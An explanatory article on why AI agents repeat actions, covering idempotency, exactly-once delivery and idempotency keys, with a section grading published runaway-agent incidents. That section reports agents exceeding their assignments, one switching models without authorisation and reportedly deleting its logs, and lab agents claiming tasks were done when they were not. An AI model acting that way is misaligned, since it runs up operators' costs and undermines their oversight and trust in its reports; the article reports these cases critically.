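# Repeated Actions by AI Agents: Idempotency, Retry Limits and Runaway Loops

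## What are idempotency, exactly-once and an agent's tool loop?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until it stops. Some actions have side effects, which are lasting changes in the world such as a payment, a sent email or a newly published version of a website. Repeating a payment can charge a customer twice, while repeating an action that only reads information wastes a little time.

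Agents repeat actions for reasons that range from a dropped network connection to a model whose working text no longer contains a record of what it did. Designers of distributed systems (programs on separate machines that cooperate by sending messages) faced the network part of this problem decades before language models existed. Much of their vocabulary, including "idempotent", "at-least-once" and "exactly-once", is now used in agent design, although it was developed for calls made by ordinary programs, which are rather different from agents.

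### The agent loop

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to charge a customer 40 dollars for the June invoice and then email a receipt. The model is the language model itself, which takes in text and produces text. Around it sits the harness, ordinary software that runs the loop and executes whatever the model asks for. A tool is a function that the harness offers to the model, with a name, a description and a list of arguments; here there are two, one for charging cards and one for sending email. Behind each tool stands a service, often another company's, which does the actual charging or mailing. The task then runs like this:

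1. The harness puts the bookkeeper's request and the descriptions of the tools into one text, the context, and passes it to the model.
2. The model produces a structured request to call the charging tool, with the customer's number and the amount.
3. The harness runs the tool, which sends a message over the network to the payment service.
4. The service charges the card and returns a confirmation, which the harness adds to the context.
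5. The harness calls the model again on the longer text. The model asks for the email tool, and the harness deals with the mail service in the same way.
6. On the next pass the model writes a plain reply with no tool call in it, and the harness ends the loop.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's software-development agent, places this cycle "at the heart of every AI agent". The model never contacts the payment service directly and works only from the text in its context. Contexts have a limited size, so the harness must also manage what stays in them, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) points out. If the harness removes old material, it may also remove the confirmation of the charge.

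An ordinary billing script has one instruction that charges the card. In an agent, no line of code fixes how many times the card gets charged, because the model's output on each pass determines whether there will be another call, and to which tool. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a loop of reasoning, calling tools, observing results and updating state that runs until the task is complete or a limit stops it. They warn that without an effective limit, the loop can keep producing side effects as well as model calls.

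### Lost requests and lost acknowledgements

Suppose the tool sends the charge request, gets no reply within thirty seconds and gives up, and the harness writes "timeout" into the context. The network may have dropped the request, in which case the service never charged the card. The service may have charged the card, but the network dropped the confirmation, known as the acknowledgement, on its way back. Or the request may still be in a queue, in which case the service will charge the card a minute later, after the caller has moved on (a late commit). The caller can't tell which happened, because it gets no reply in any of these cases.

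Engineers were stating this uncertainty in their guarantees by 1984. That year, *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls*, by Birrell and Nelson, described a system built for computers at Xerox. A remote procedure call lets a program on one machine call a function on another almost as if it were local. If a call returned, the function had run exactly once. If the call failed, the function had run either once or not at all, and "the user is not told which." A slow function did not by itself make a call fail, because the system set no limit on how long a function could take and the calling machine sent periodic probes to check that the other machine was still up. But after a crash or a broken connection, the caller could not tell whether the function had run.

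Adding more acknowledgements doesn't solve this, because any acknowledgement can itself be lost, including one that confirms another. Even an acknowledgement that arrives may not show that the recipient acted on the message. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes how the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a packet to the sender for every message it delivered to a machine. These packets were never very helpful to applications, because they confirmed only delivery.

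An agent can't always tell from a tool's response whether its action took effect. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, write a tool call as a tuple (*a*, *r*, *S*, *S′*), where *a* is the action, *r* is the response, and *S* and *S′* are the true states of the world before and after. They call a tool atomic when the response faithfully encodes the change from *S* to *S′*. A timeout does not meet this condition, because it doesn't show whether the server carried out the action. Agents are usually advised to reflect and try again after a failed step, which makes sense if the step really failed. But if a payment went through and only the response was lost, trying again takes the money a second time.

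*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) defines precisely when two hidden outcomes "look the same" to an agent. Outcomes *s* and *s′* are observation-equivalent for a response *o* if both are equally likely to produce it, *P*(*o* | *s*) = *P*(*o* | *s′*), and if every query made before the effect becomes visible returns the same result under both. When the response is a timeout, a request that never ran, one that ran but whose reply was lost, and one still on its way are observation-equivalent.

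Li ran agents in a sandbox of simulated services, on tasks much like the bookkeeper's, in matched pairs of worlds that differed only in whether a timed-out action had taken effect. The agent's first move after the timeout was the same in 87% of 136 such pairs. When agents ran twice in the same world, the first moves matched in 82% of 272 pairs, so the action's hidden outcome had no detectable influence on what the agents did.

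Some errors are unambiguous. If the payment service replies that the card number is invalid, the caller knows that no charge was made. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for shared infrastructure between agents, therefore separates "no response received" from "explicit failure received". It lets the caller resend a read-only query after a short delay. If a submission may already have taken effect, it requires the caller to ask about the original request before sending anything new.

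### At-most-once and at-least-once

Asking the service what happened is called a read-back. It can settle the matter if the service offers such a query and the answer is up to date. If the caller has only the timeout, it can't tell the possible histories apart, so it must either stop in all of them or resend in all of them. The table counts the resulting charges, assuming a second request gets through.

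| What became of the first request | Caller stops | Caller sends again |
|---|---|---|
| The network dropped it | 0 charges | 1 charge |
| The service executed it; the reply went missing | 1 charge | 2 charges |
| It is still in flight and will execute later | 1 charge | 2 charges |

Neither column has a 1 in every row. Resending at random doesn't fix this. If the caller resends with probability *p*, it omits the charge with probability 1 − *p* when the request was lost, and duplicates it with probability *p* when the reply was lost. The two error rates add up to 1 for any *p*.

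A caller that never resends a request follows the at-most-once rule, which allows losses but no duplicates. A caller that keeps resending until it gets an answer follows at-least-once, which allows duplicates but no losses. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, success under at-least-once means the function ran one or more times, and failure means it may have run, possibly several times. Under at-most-once, success means it ran exactly once, and failure means it may have run once. Both rules are in wide use. The slides list the file-sharing system NFS and the internet's name-lookup system DNS under at-least-once, and the programming language Go's remote calls under at-most-once.

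The action determines which rule does less harm. A shop might well prefer sending two copies of a receipt to sending none, but it wants to charge the customer exactly once.

### Exactly-once from retries and deduplication

Exactly-once means that a required effect happens one time, neither lost nor duplicated. In the slides, success under exactly-once means that the function ran exactly once, and the call never returns failure. The table shows that no single choice by the caller achieves this, but the caller and receiver can achieve it together. The caller resends until it gets an answer, which handles losses, and the receiver performs deduplication, which means recognising copies and not executing them again.

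Birrell and Nelson's system already had a way to discard duplicate requests. Every call carried an identifier made up of the calling machine, the calling process and a sequence number that only went up. The receiving machine kept a table of the last number from each process and discarded any request whose number was not higher, which caught resent requests because they kept their old numbers. The receiver could delete an idle connection's entry after perhaps five minutes, when late copies were no longer expected, so the protection depended on an assumption about how late a copy could arrive.

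Their system still fell short of exactly-once when a machine crashed, because the caller eventually gave up and reported an exception. Li gives a short proof that a request takes effect exactly once if two conditions hold. The service executes requests bearing the same identifier (an idempotency key) at most once and answers repeats with the original outcome, and the caller keeps sending the request with the same key until an acknowledgement arrives. Every copy carries that key, including a late original and any copy the network delivers twice, so at most one of them takes effect. Because the caller keeps trying until it receives the acknowledgement, at least one does. The proof no longer applies if the caller gives up early or changes the key, or if the service discards the key.

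Even a queue that delivers every message exactly once can't guarantee that the action a message requests will happen exactly once. Brooker (2014) considered a queue that did this perfectly, with workers taking tasks from it and performing actions that have side effects. If a worker marks a task as finished and crashes before charging a card, the charge is lost. If it charges the card and crashes before marking the task as finished, the task still looks undone and another worker will charge the card again. Brooker knew of no nice general solution for all side effects and suspected that none exists, but recommended idempotence as the simplest approach that works well in practice.

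### Idempotence

In mathematics a function *f* is idempotent if applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once:

*f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

Taking the absolute value is a standard example, since the absolute value of −3 is 3 and the absolute value of 3 is still 3. Jessitron (2013), in *Idempotence in math and computing*, objects that this definition covers only functions of one argument whose output can serve as their input, which describes few operations in real programs. Programmers use the term more loosely to mean that running an operation again has no further effect. The two definitions agree if *x* is the whole state of the system and *f* is what the operation does to it. "Set the invoice's status to paid" is idempotent because a second run leaves the state unchanged. "Add 10 dollars to the balance" is not, because a second run adds another 10 dollars.

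| Idempotent | Not idempotent | Result of running the second one twice |
|---|---|---|
| Set the invoice's status to "paid" | Add 10 dollars to the balance | The balance rises by 20 dollars |
| Write these values to row 12, replacing what is there | Insert a new row with these values | Two identical rows |
| Refund charge 881 in full | Charge the card 40 dollars | The customer pays 80 dollars |
| List the emails sent today | Email the receipt | The customer gets two receipts |

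Both halves of the bookkeeper's task are in the "not idempotent" column. They are typical. In Li's sandbox, whose tools follow common commercial practice, creating tickets, adding comments, inserting rows, triggering deployments and sending mail all make something new on every call unless the service uses a key to detect repeats.

The definition concerns effects, so the reply may differ from one run to the next. Deleting a file twice leaves the disk in the same state as deleting it once, though the second attempt may produce a "not found" error. Usage varies, and Oracle's *ONC+ Developer's Guide*, the manual for a remote-call system with at-least-once semantics, has a stricter requirement that procedures return the same *result* each time. The definition also covers only repeats with no other operation in between. If a clerk marks an invoice "refunded" and a duplicate of an earlier "set status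 to paid" request then arrives, it overwrites the clerk's entry even though the request is idempotent.

Idempotency is useful because a designer can often rewrite an operation to make it idempotent. "Charge the card 40 dollars" is not idempotent, but "charge 40 dollars for the June invoice unless that charge has already gone through" is, provided the service checks and charges in one indivisible step. Pat Helland's 2012 essay *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition* made the case for idempotence to working programmers, and its subtitle sums up the idea well: "Messages may be retried. Idempotence means that's OK." Birrell and Nelson were already using identifiers to discard duplicate calls in 1984, and Saltzer and his co-authors wrote that same year about which layer of a system should discard duplicates.

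### Where a repeated action comes from

The customer's card can be charged a second time for different reasons. The transport may resend the request, or the client library may, which is the ready-made code that a tool uses to communicate with a service. These libraries commonly retry automatically, and Li imitates their defaults with a layer that repeats a call up to three times after a timeout, a server error or a rate-limit response. The model still makes only one request and receives one result. The network may also deliver one request twice (redelivery) without producing an error.

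A crash can have the same effect. If the harness or the machine it runs on crashes after the charge but before saving a record of it, the restarted program may run that step again.

The model may also decide to make the charge again. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposal for the design of business tools, lists timeouts, ambiguous observations and truncated context among the reasons a model may repeat a call, and gives the example of an agent that opens the same support ticket twice. In the bookkeeper's task, the model might read "timeout" as "failed", or conclude that the customer hasn't paid because the confirmation was cut from its context.

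Repeats from this last source predate agents. Saltzer and colleagues pointed out that a network that suppresses every duplicate it creates still can't suppress those the application creates, because they look like different messages to the network. Their example was a person at a terminal who, puzzled by the lack of response, logs in to the remote computer a second time. They argued that only the application has the knowledge to detect such a repeat.

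A model that repeats an action is in some ways more like that puzzled user than like a retrying library. The library resends the same request, and a replayed step at least occupies the same place in the same program, but a model writes each call anew and may word the receipt differently or describe the payment in other terms. Conversely, two identical calls may both be intended, as when a customer buys the same item twice.

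*Agent-First Tool API* proposes enforcing deduplication on every tool that writes, and says that this eliminates "an entire class of agent-induced data corruption." Saltzer and his co-authors would have asked what information the deduplicating layer has about the caller's purpose. It remains a question whether remedies designed for resent messages and crashed programs also work when a model has decided to repeat an action.

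## Which runaway agents have been documented?

A runaway agent keeps acting or spending well beyond what its task needs, and nothing stops it. Published cases might show whether expensive repeats come from software resending requests or from models repeating actions, but the evidence is uneven because most accounts come from people who never saw the agent's logs.

An account is first-hand if its author ran the agent, dealt with it directly or investigated what it did. It is second-hand if it repeats someone else's identifiable account, and untraceable if nobody can trace it to someone in a position to know. Parts of one story can have different grades. For example, a bystander may have watched an agent misbehave but know about the bill only because the agent's owner mentioned it.

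### The DN42 network scan

On 9 May 2026 an AI agent posted a request to the administrators of DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise with the technology behind the internet's backbones. The agent's user wanted an index of the network. The agent asked an administrator to register the agent because its instructions did not allow it to write code in repositories. It mentioned a deadline the following week, when its key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, would expire. Members told the agent to read the registration guide and closed the request. Lan Tian, a participant in the network, published an account four days after the request, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026).

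The agent had full access to its operator's AWS account. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, it chose five large virtual machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit connection, plus load balancers and other services. The setup was meant to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity." Most of DN42 runs on small rented servers, and community members estimated that one $5-a-month server could have handled the whole job.

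The oversized design took only one bad decision, but the operator blamed the bill on repetition. The agent had described its machines in a template for AWS CloudFormation, a service that creates everything in a template as one unit, called a stack. It then deployed the same template repeatedly, and each duplicate stack added to the cost.

CloudFormation gives some protection against duplicates because it identifies a stack by its name within an account and region. Deploying a template again under the same name updates the existing stack or produces an error, so a second complete copy needs a new name or another region. The model may have written a new command with a different name each time, perhaps because it no longer had a record of the earlier deployment. Or it may have written a script that generated a new name on every run, and other software then retried the script. The published record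 does not show how the duplicates arose, so they can't be attributed with confidence to the model or to the software around it.

The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours. InfoQ reports that the operator noticed the problem when AWS charged their card $6,531.30, since AWS's billing data can lag a day behind the spending. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed."

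Lan Tian witnessed the agent's dealings with the DN42 community and reproduces chat logs from the network's channel, with some editing for format and grouping. Members of the network could not see inside the AWS account, so the size of the bill and the explanation for it depend on what the operator told them. InfoQ's version relies on Lan Tian's.

Lan Tian describes members' efforts to waste the agent's outbound AWS traffic, which Amazon charges for, and to trap it in "tarpits", which feed an automated visitor endless material. Some of the 6,531.30 dollars may therefore be due to their interference as well as the duplicate stacks.

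### The accounting agent

An agent at an unnamed financial-services company repeated an operation that kept failing, whereas the DN42 agent apparently repeated one that worked. The company had deployed the agent to reconcile anomalies in an accounting ledger, with permission to read and write directly in internal billing databases. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) reports that the agent reached a corrupted null value, the marker a database uses for a missing entry, and called a formatting tool to handle the record. The tool failed, and the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. The calls cost about 50,000 dollars, and the loop disrupted live business transactions.

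These figures imply more than four calls a second, at a little over three dollars each. A single model that waits for each result before choosing its next step is unlikely to work that fast, because a large model commonly takes several seconds to respond. It is probable that either many attempts ran in parallel or each of the model's decisions set off a batch of calls. Churchill describes a "recursive reasoning loop", which fits either explanation, but does not say which service charged for the calls or how the loop ended.

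In Churchill's account, the tool failed and the agent received the failure, so it was clear that the formatting had not succeeded. Nothing suggests that a reply was lost. If the account is right, this was semantic repetition, in which the model chooses again to do something already done or keeps trying something that cannot work. There was very little reason to expect a different result from retrying the same corrupted value with the same broken tool, whereas there is at least some reason to expect one when a payment library resends a request after a timeout.

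Churchill works at Workloft, a company that runs its own agents, and credits the story to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google's security-consulting business. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report in a news article, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Mandiant bases the report on field observations by its own staff and Google's threat-intelligence group, so the account probably comes from someone with direct knowledge of the incident. Churchill's detailed version is still second-hand, and it is hard for outsiders to check because the company is anonymous.

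### The 47,000 dollar story and other uncertain bills

The figures in the most widely repeated case are inconsistent. In *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, Anhaia describes four agents that could message one another, built in the style of LangChain, a popular software library for agents. The analyser agent asked the verifier agent for clarification, and the verifier replied with more instructions. The analyser expanded its work and asked for confirmation, and the verifier asked for changes again. Anhaia says this went on for eleven days and that the team discovered it from a monthly invoice for $47,000.

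Anhaia also lists weekly costs of 127, 891, 6,240 and 18,400 dollars. These add up to 25,658 dollars, which leaves 21,342 of the total unexplained. An eleven-day loop also can't span four weeks. The loop might have started late in the month, after a period of ordinary use, and a few expensive days in a fifth week, which Anhaia doesn't mention, might make up the missing money.

The growth in cost is also strange for two agents passing messages back and forth. If they do this at a steady pace and every model call includes the whole conversation so far, the cost of the *n*th call is roughly proportional to *n*, and the total cost after time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*². Weekly costs would then be in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7, so a first week at 127 dollars would lead to a fourth at 889 dollars. Anhaia's weekly costs are in the ratio 1 : 7 : 49 : 145. Something else must have been growing,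 such as the number of conversations running at once or the system's ordinary workload.

Anhaia traces the story to a post on Medium, a site where anyone can publish, and to a write-up by the outlet Tech Startups in November 2025. The Medium post mentioned only four LangChain agents, and Tech Startups added separate roles for them in research, analysis, verification and summary. The account of the loop is second-hand, and Anhaia names no company or engineer who could confirm the 47,000 dollar total. The story may well have started with a real loop and a real bill, but its numbers are too inconsistent to use as measurements.

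There is an unverified claim that a runaway agent cost its owner $30,000 on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for renting access to models. InfoQ describes a large Bedrock bill, but attackers ran it up using stolen keys. Key theft needs different remedies from a runaway agent, because the calls did what the attackers wanted.

Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports a larger sum. On 10 July 2026, someone asked OpenAI's Codex agent to validate a user interface. From that one prompt, it launched 826 child tasks (pieces of agent work started by a parent agent). It expanded the job into server infrastructure, login systems, auditing and release work, and switched to a more powerful model without authorisation. Cross reports an estimated token cost of $78,000, or about $94 per child task, and says there were no spending caps or alerts. Tokens are the units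 of text by which model use is priced.

This account is second-hand, and an estimate of token costs is weaker evidence than an invoice. It is also unclear how much the agent repeated itself. If the child tasks all did different work, the agent ran far beyond its assignment without repeating any of it.

Cross adds that the agent deleted most of its own logs, which would make the count of 826 difficult to check. Such a deletion would be unusual. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue maintained by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR found none in which an agent took effective steps to erase evidence from its transcripts or other logs. An agent might also delete logs without meaning to conceal anything, for example while tidying up files.

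### Loops in a laboratory

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence in *Agents of Chaos*, because they ran the agents themselves and published the full chat logs. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with agents on two chat servers. Four of the agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with persistent storage and unrestricted command-line access. The researchers also encouraged the agents to set up email accounts. The harness was OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools, messaging and a scheduler.

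The researchers observed agents caught in conversational loops, in which each agent's message prompted another reply. They also found that agents had started background processes without any stopping condition. Both can happen even when each agent loop ends properly, with a plain reply from the model. If that reply goes to another agent, it starts a new run of that agent, whose answer then starts a new run of the first. Each run may be short while the exchange as a whole continues indefinitely. Once an agent has launched a background process, the operating system keeps it running even if the model is never called again.

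OpenClaw can also start an agent without a new message from anyone. By default, it gives the agent a turn, called a heartbeat, every 30 minutes, with a prompt to follow a checklist stored in a file. The agents could edit that file, so an agent could in principle leave itself an instruction that it would read again at every heartbeat. OpenClaw also supports cron jobs, which run tasks at set times.

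The agents rarely used either mechanism to pursue a goal on their own, which surprised Shapira and colleagues. Even when instructed to act autonomously, the agents usually asked their owners for detailed directions, and people initiated most of what they did. Software faults may have contributed, since heartbeats and scheduled tasks often failed to run, but the pattern continued after an upgrade fixed part of the problem. The loops occurred among mostly passive agents, so an agent evidently doesn't need an ambitious goal or much initiative to keep consuming resources.

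An owner can't always rely on an agent to report correctly whether it has stopped a process. In several of the study's cases, agents said they had completed a task when the state of the machine showed otherwise. The list of running processes is a more reliable check.

The study is first-hand evidence that these failures can occur with real models and tools, but it wasn't designed to measure how often they occur. The researchers set out to break the agents, and their methods included deliberate attempts to exhaust resources. Shapira and colleagues point out that a single concrete counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. That is a good reason to search for failures this way, but eleven case studies found through such a search can't be turned into a failure rate.

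### How common are runaway agents?

The incidents outside the laboratory don't give a rate either, because none of the accounts includes a total such as the number of agent runs or hours worked. Without one, we can't tell whether three or four large bills came from ten thousand runs or ten billion.

The cases are also unlikely to be typical. People write about bills for thousands of dollars, but rarely about an agent that repeated a search forty times before a limit ended the run. The published costs are therefore a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary loop. Some harmful repeats cost the operator almost nothing. An agent that emails a customer the same receipt six times may add a few cents to the operator's bill, and the operator might hear about it only if the customer complains.

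Publicity can also inflate the count. The $47,000 story has appeared on at least three sites, and a reader who finds each version separately might count three incidents.

METR's catalogue shows how strongly a collection of incidents can depend on who publishes. Of its 44 cases, 18 came from METR's own evaluations, and companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, including 21 from system cards (the reports that accompany new models) published by a single company, Anthropic. That number probably reflects how much Anthropic discloses more than how its models compare with others. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies never reported or never caught. Much more severe runaway loops may also have gone unreported or unnoticed, especially in private accounts where the operator paid the bill without telling anyone.

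## How does an idempotency key make a retry safe?

Idempotency keys are a well-tested remedy for repeats that software produces. If the harness resends the bookkeeper's 40-dollar charge with the original key, the payment service charges the card only once. How well this works depends on what the service stores, how long it keeps that record and how the caller made the key.

### What the service does with the key

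Bhayani, in *Designing Idempotent API Endpoints for Payments*, sets out the usual procedure:

1. The service looks up the caller's account and the key, as a pair, in a fast database.
2. If it finds nothing, it reserves the key by inserting a record marked "in progress".
3. It charges the card.
4. It saves its response, marks the record "completed" and replies.
5. If the same key arrives again, the service finds the completed record, skips the charge and sends the saved response.

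Steps 1 and 2 have to happen as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two copies of the request that arrive a millisecond apart could both find no record and both charge the card. A database can prevent this by rejecting a second record with the same account and key, so only one copy can make the reservation.

If a copy arrives while the first request is still running, the service has no saved response to send, so it rejects the copy with HTTP status code 409, "Conflict". *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, advises callers to wait and try again with the same key, because a new key can start a second operation. A model that receives only the word "conflict" could easily treat the charge as failed, so it is safer for the harness to wait and retry.

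A request may also reuse a key with different parameters, such as an amount of 45 dollars instead of the original 40. Replaying the saved response would confirm the wrong amount, and executing the request would perform a second action under a key meant to allow only one. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company compares the new parameters with the original ones and returns an error if they differ.

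These rules do not yet have a finished standard. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes one through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. The version of 22 October 2026, a working-group draft, defines a header, a labelled field that accompanies a web request, to carry the key. It recommends code 400 if a required key is missing, 409 if the original request is still running and 422 if someone reuses a key with different contents. A service may check for different contents by computing a fingerprint of the whole request or only of selected fields. The choice matters for agents because a service that checks only the customer and the amount would accept a retry with a reworded memo.

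The working group has not settled what a service should return when a duplicate request arrives after the original has finished. Under the current wording, the response should be consistent with the request having been completed as the user intended, but it need not be the original response. Version 1 of Stripe's interface replays the saved response, even if it was a server error. Version 2 doesn't repeat successful work, but it tries to complete work that failed and returns an updated response.

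Many companies adopted keys without waiting for a standard, and their conventions differ. According to Jena and colleagues, Stripe and Adyen use a header called Idempotency-Key, PayPal calls its header PayPal-Request-Id, and Square puts the key in the request body. A caller can't assume that a service will honour a key unless the service documents this. If a service ignores an unfamiliar header, the first attempt will succeed as usual, and the problem will show only when a retry creates a duplicate.

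### Crashes and expired keys

A service can crash after charging the card but before saving the response. The record then remains "in progress", which doesn't show whether the charge happened. If the service deletes the record, a retry could charge the card again, but if it keeps the record, every retry is blocked.

Munjal gave one solution in a talk at a developers' conference on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. The service should save the effect and the key in a single database transaction, which either completes entirely or changes nothing, and only then reply. This works well if the effect is a database entry, such as a new support ticket. But a card charge happens in a bank's systems, outside the reach of a transaction in the service's own database. The service then has to wait for the bank's reply, just as the agent waits for the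 service's, and it needs a key that the bank will recognise.

For this reason, a caller can't always learn what happened by retrying with the same key. Stripe advises treating a response with code 500, a general server error, as indeterminate, because the operation may still have had side effects. In version 1, retrying with the same key returns the same saved error for as long as Stripe keeps it. This prevents a second charge, but the caller must find out another way, such as by looking up the payment, whether the first one went through. Stripe suggests attaching the caller's own reference number to each new object so that the caller can find it later. Li's proof of exactly-once assumed that the service answers repeats with the original outcome, which a saved error of this kind doesn't provide.

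Services also delete old keys. Chargebee, a billing company, recognises a repeated key for 30 minutes. Stripe does so for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its API and for 30 days in version 2. If a version 1 retry arrives after Stripe has deleted its key, Stripe treats it as a new request and can charge the card again. If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe advises investigating instead of retrying with either the old key or a new one.

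These windows suit a program that retries within seconds or minutes. An agent may pause for much longer, for instance while waiting for a person to approve the next step. If it stops on Friday with a charge unresolved and resumes on Monday, its version 1 key may no longer prevent a duplicate charge.

### Four ways to make a key

A good key stays the same when software resends an operation and changes when the user wants a second operation. The table compares four ways to generate the key.

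| How the caller makes the key | Same key when software resends? | Different keys for two intended, identical orders? |
|---|---|---|
| A random value for each attempt | No | Yes |
| A random value for each operation | Yes, if the caller saved it | Yes |
| A hash of the arguments | Yes | No |
| An identifier for the workflow step | Yes | Yes, if each order has its own step |

According to Munjal, the caller makes the key before the first attempt and reuses it on every retry. The caller must also save the key before sending anything, or a crash will erase it. A new random value for each attempt gives no protection, because every retry looks like a new request. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, part of Amazon's advice on building agents, warns against random identifiers generated at retry time. Stripe and the IETF draft both recommend random identifiers,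 but with one value for the whole operation.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, so if the key is a hash of the request's arguments, a restarted program can recompute it without having saved it. But if a customer orders the same item twice, both orders have the same arguments and therefore the same key, so the service discards the second. If a model writes the request afresh for a retry and changes the wording slightly, the key changes and the service may repeat the action.

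AWS recommends creating the key by hashing the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the body of the request together. Including the workflow identifier gives identical orders different keys if they belong to different workflows. Two identical orders within one workflow still get the same key.

In *Agent Idempotency Is an Orchestration Contract, Not a Tool Property*, Pan builds the key from the identifiers of the agent's run and the logical step, the name of the tool, and the business object, such as an order number. The key leaves out the model's arguments, so it stays the same if the model writes the currency in lower case the second time, whereas AWS's key would change.

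If a retry keeps the same key but alters the request, a service like Stripe will reject it as a mismatch. This prevents a duplicate but leaves the agent with an error to handle. Pan therefore has the harness check the key first and return any saved result without contacting the service. But a real correction, such as changing the amount from 40 to 45 dollars, would also get the old result unless the harness recognised it as a new step.

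A programmer can number the steps of a fixed workflow in advance, but an agent that chooses its own actions has no preset list of steps. The harness must therefore determine whether a new call belongs to an earlier step. If it numbers the calls in order, a repeated decision gets a new number and a new key.

### Who should hold the key

A model could write the key as one of the tool's arguments, but it would then have to copy the key correctly into every later attempt. If the harness trimmed the key from the model's context, the model might invent a new one.

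MCP already relies on models to carry another kind of identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a server that needs to remember a shopping basket return a basket number, which the model includes in later calls. Creating the basket is still unsafe to repeat, because if the reply containing the number is lost, the model has no number to send back and a second call creates a second basket. An idempotency key can prevent this duplicate because the caller creates the key before sending the first request.

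The harness is a better place for the key. When the model requests a charge, the harness can generate a key, save it to disk and attach it to the request. Every automatic retry then uses the saved key, and the model never needs to see it. A workflow engine, software that records each step so an interrupted program can resume, can do the same and build the key from its existing step identifiers.

This arrangement can still allow duplicate charges. Pan describes a customer whom an agent charged three times after a single message. The tool, the database and the payment processor all handled keys correctly, but the model had issued three calls, each with its own identifier and key, so the harness treated them as separate charges. Pan's remedy is to give all three calls the same key, which requires the harness to recognize them as one intended charge.

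### A key with a time bucket

Adding the time to a hash looks like a way to separate a retry from a later order. Mansoor and colleagues propose the key

*k* = hash(agent, action, payload, time bucket)

where the payload is the content of the request and a time bucket is a fixed interval of the clock. They leave the length of the interval open, so take 60 seconds. Seconds 0 to 59 fall in the first bucket and seconds 60 to 119 in the second.

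Suppose the harness sends the 40-dollar charge at second 59, loses the reply and sends it again at second 61 with a newly computed key. The two attempts fall in different buckets, so they have different keys and the service executes both. Now suppose a customer deliberately places two identical orders, at seconds 5 and 40. They fall in the same bucket and have the same key, so the service executes only the first.

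Changing the length of the bucket trades one error for the other. If the bucket lasts *B* seconds and the first request arrives at a random moment, a second request *g* seconds later gets the same key with probability

P(same key) = 1 − *g*/*B* for *g* < *B*, and 0 otherwise.

With 60-second buckets, a retry after 30 seconds has a 50% chance of getting a new key and charging the customer twice. With one-hour buckets, that chance falls below 1%, but two intended orders ten minutes apart have an 83% chance of being treated as one. The odds are calculated the same way for retries and new orders because the key doesn't record which one the caller intended.

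Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper, a layer of code around each tool call, avoids the boundary problem during its own retries by reusing one key. The problem returns if a restarted harness recomputes the key or if the model issues the call again, which are the cases where a recomputable key should help most. A saved random key or a step identifier handles the restart better because neither depends on the clock.

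### Retrying for the same result or a different one

A caller may retry to recover the result of an operation whose reply was lost, or to replace a model's bad answer with a new one. Pan argues in *Idempotency Is Not Optional in LLM Pipelines* that confusing these two purposes causes many faults in practice.

Suppose the harness prompts the model to read the amount from an invoice and return it as a number, and the model returns "forty dollars". The harness rejects this and tries again. If it saves model responses under idempotency keys and reuses the same key, it will get "forty dollars" back every time. The retry needs a new key, and Pan suggests making one by adding an attempt number or a hash of the previous error. The new prompt should also include the error, so that the model is more likely to answer differently. Generating text again costs money but has no lasting side effects.

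The same rule is unsafe for the charge, because if the harness adds an attempt number to the payment key after a timeout, the second attempt has a new key and may charge the card again. This is easy to do by accident when a single "maximum retries" setting governs both cases, and Pan recommends separate settings.

If Stripe rejects a charge because a parameter is invalid, no charge is made and the model can fix the parameter. The corrected call should have a new key, but Stripe tells callers to establish first that the original didn't succeed and isn't still running. The caller of a write should therefore change the key only if it knows the earlier attempt had no effect, or if it wants a second effect.

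The error format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes this rule harder to follow. It uses the same error flag for "API failures", invalid dates and broken business rules, and treats them all as errors that a model can use to correct itself and "retry with adjusted parameters". Adjusting the parameters makes sense for an invalid date, but a failed call to a payment service may leave it unclear whether the payment went through. If the model retries that call with adjusted parameters, the harness will probably treat it as a new operation and give it a new key. The harness should determine what happened to the first attempt before it lets the model make another.

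### Services that don't accept keys

Some services don't accept keys but have operations that are safe to repeat. An upsert inserts a row if none exists and otherwise updates the existing one. It needs a natural identifier, one the item already has, such as an invoice number. "Create or update the entry for invoice 118" leaves one entry however many times it runs. The web's PUT method is similar because the caller chooses the item's address, so a repeat overwrites the same item. PUT and DELETE are idempotent by definition, as Jena and colleagues note, while POST, the usual method for creating things, is not.

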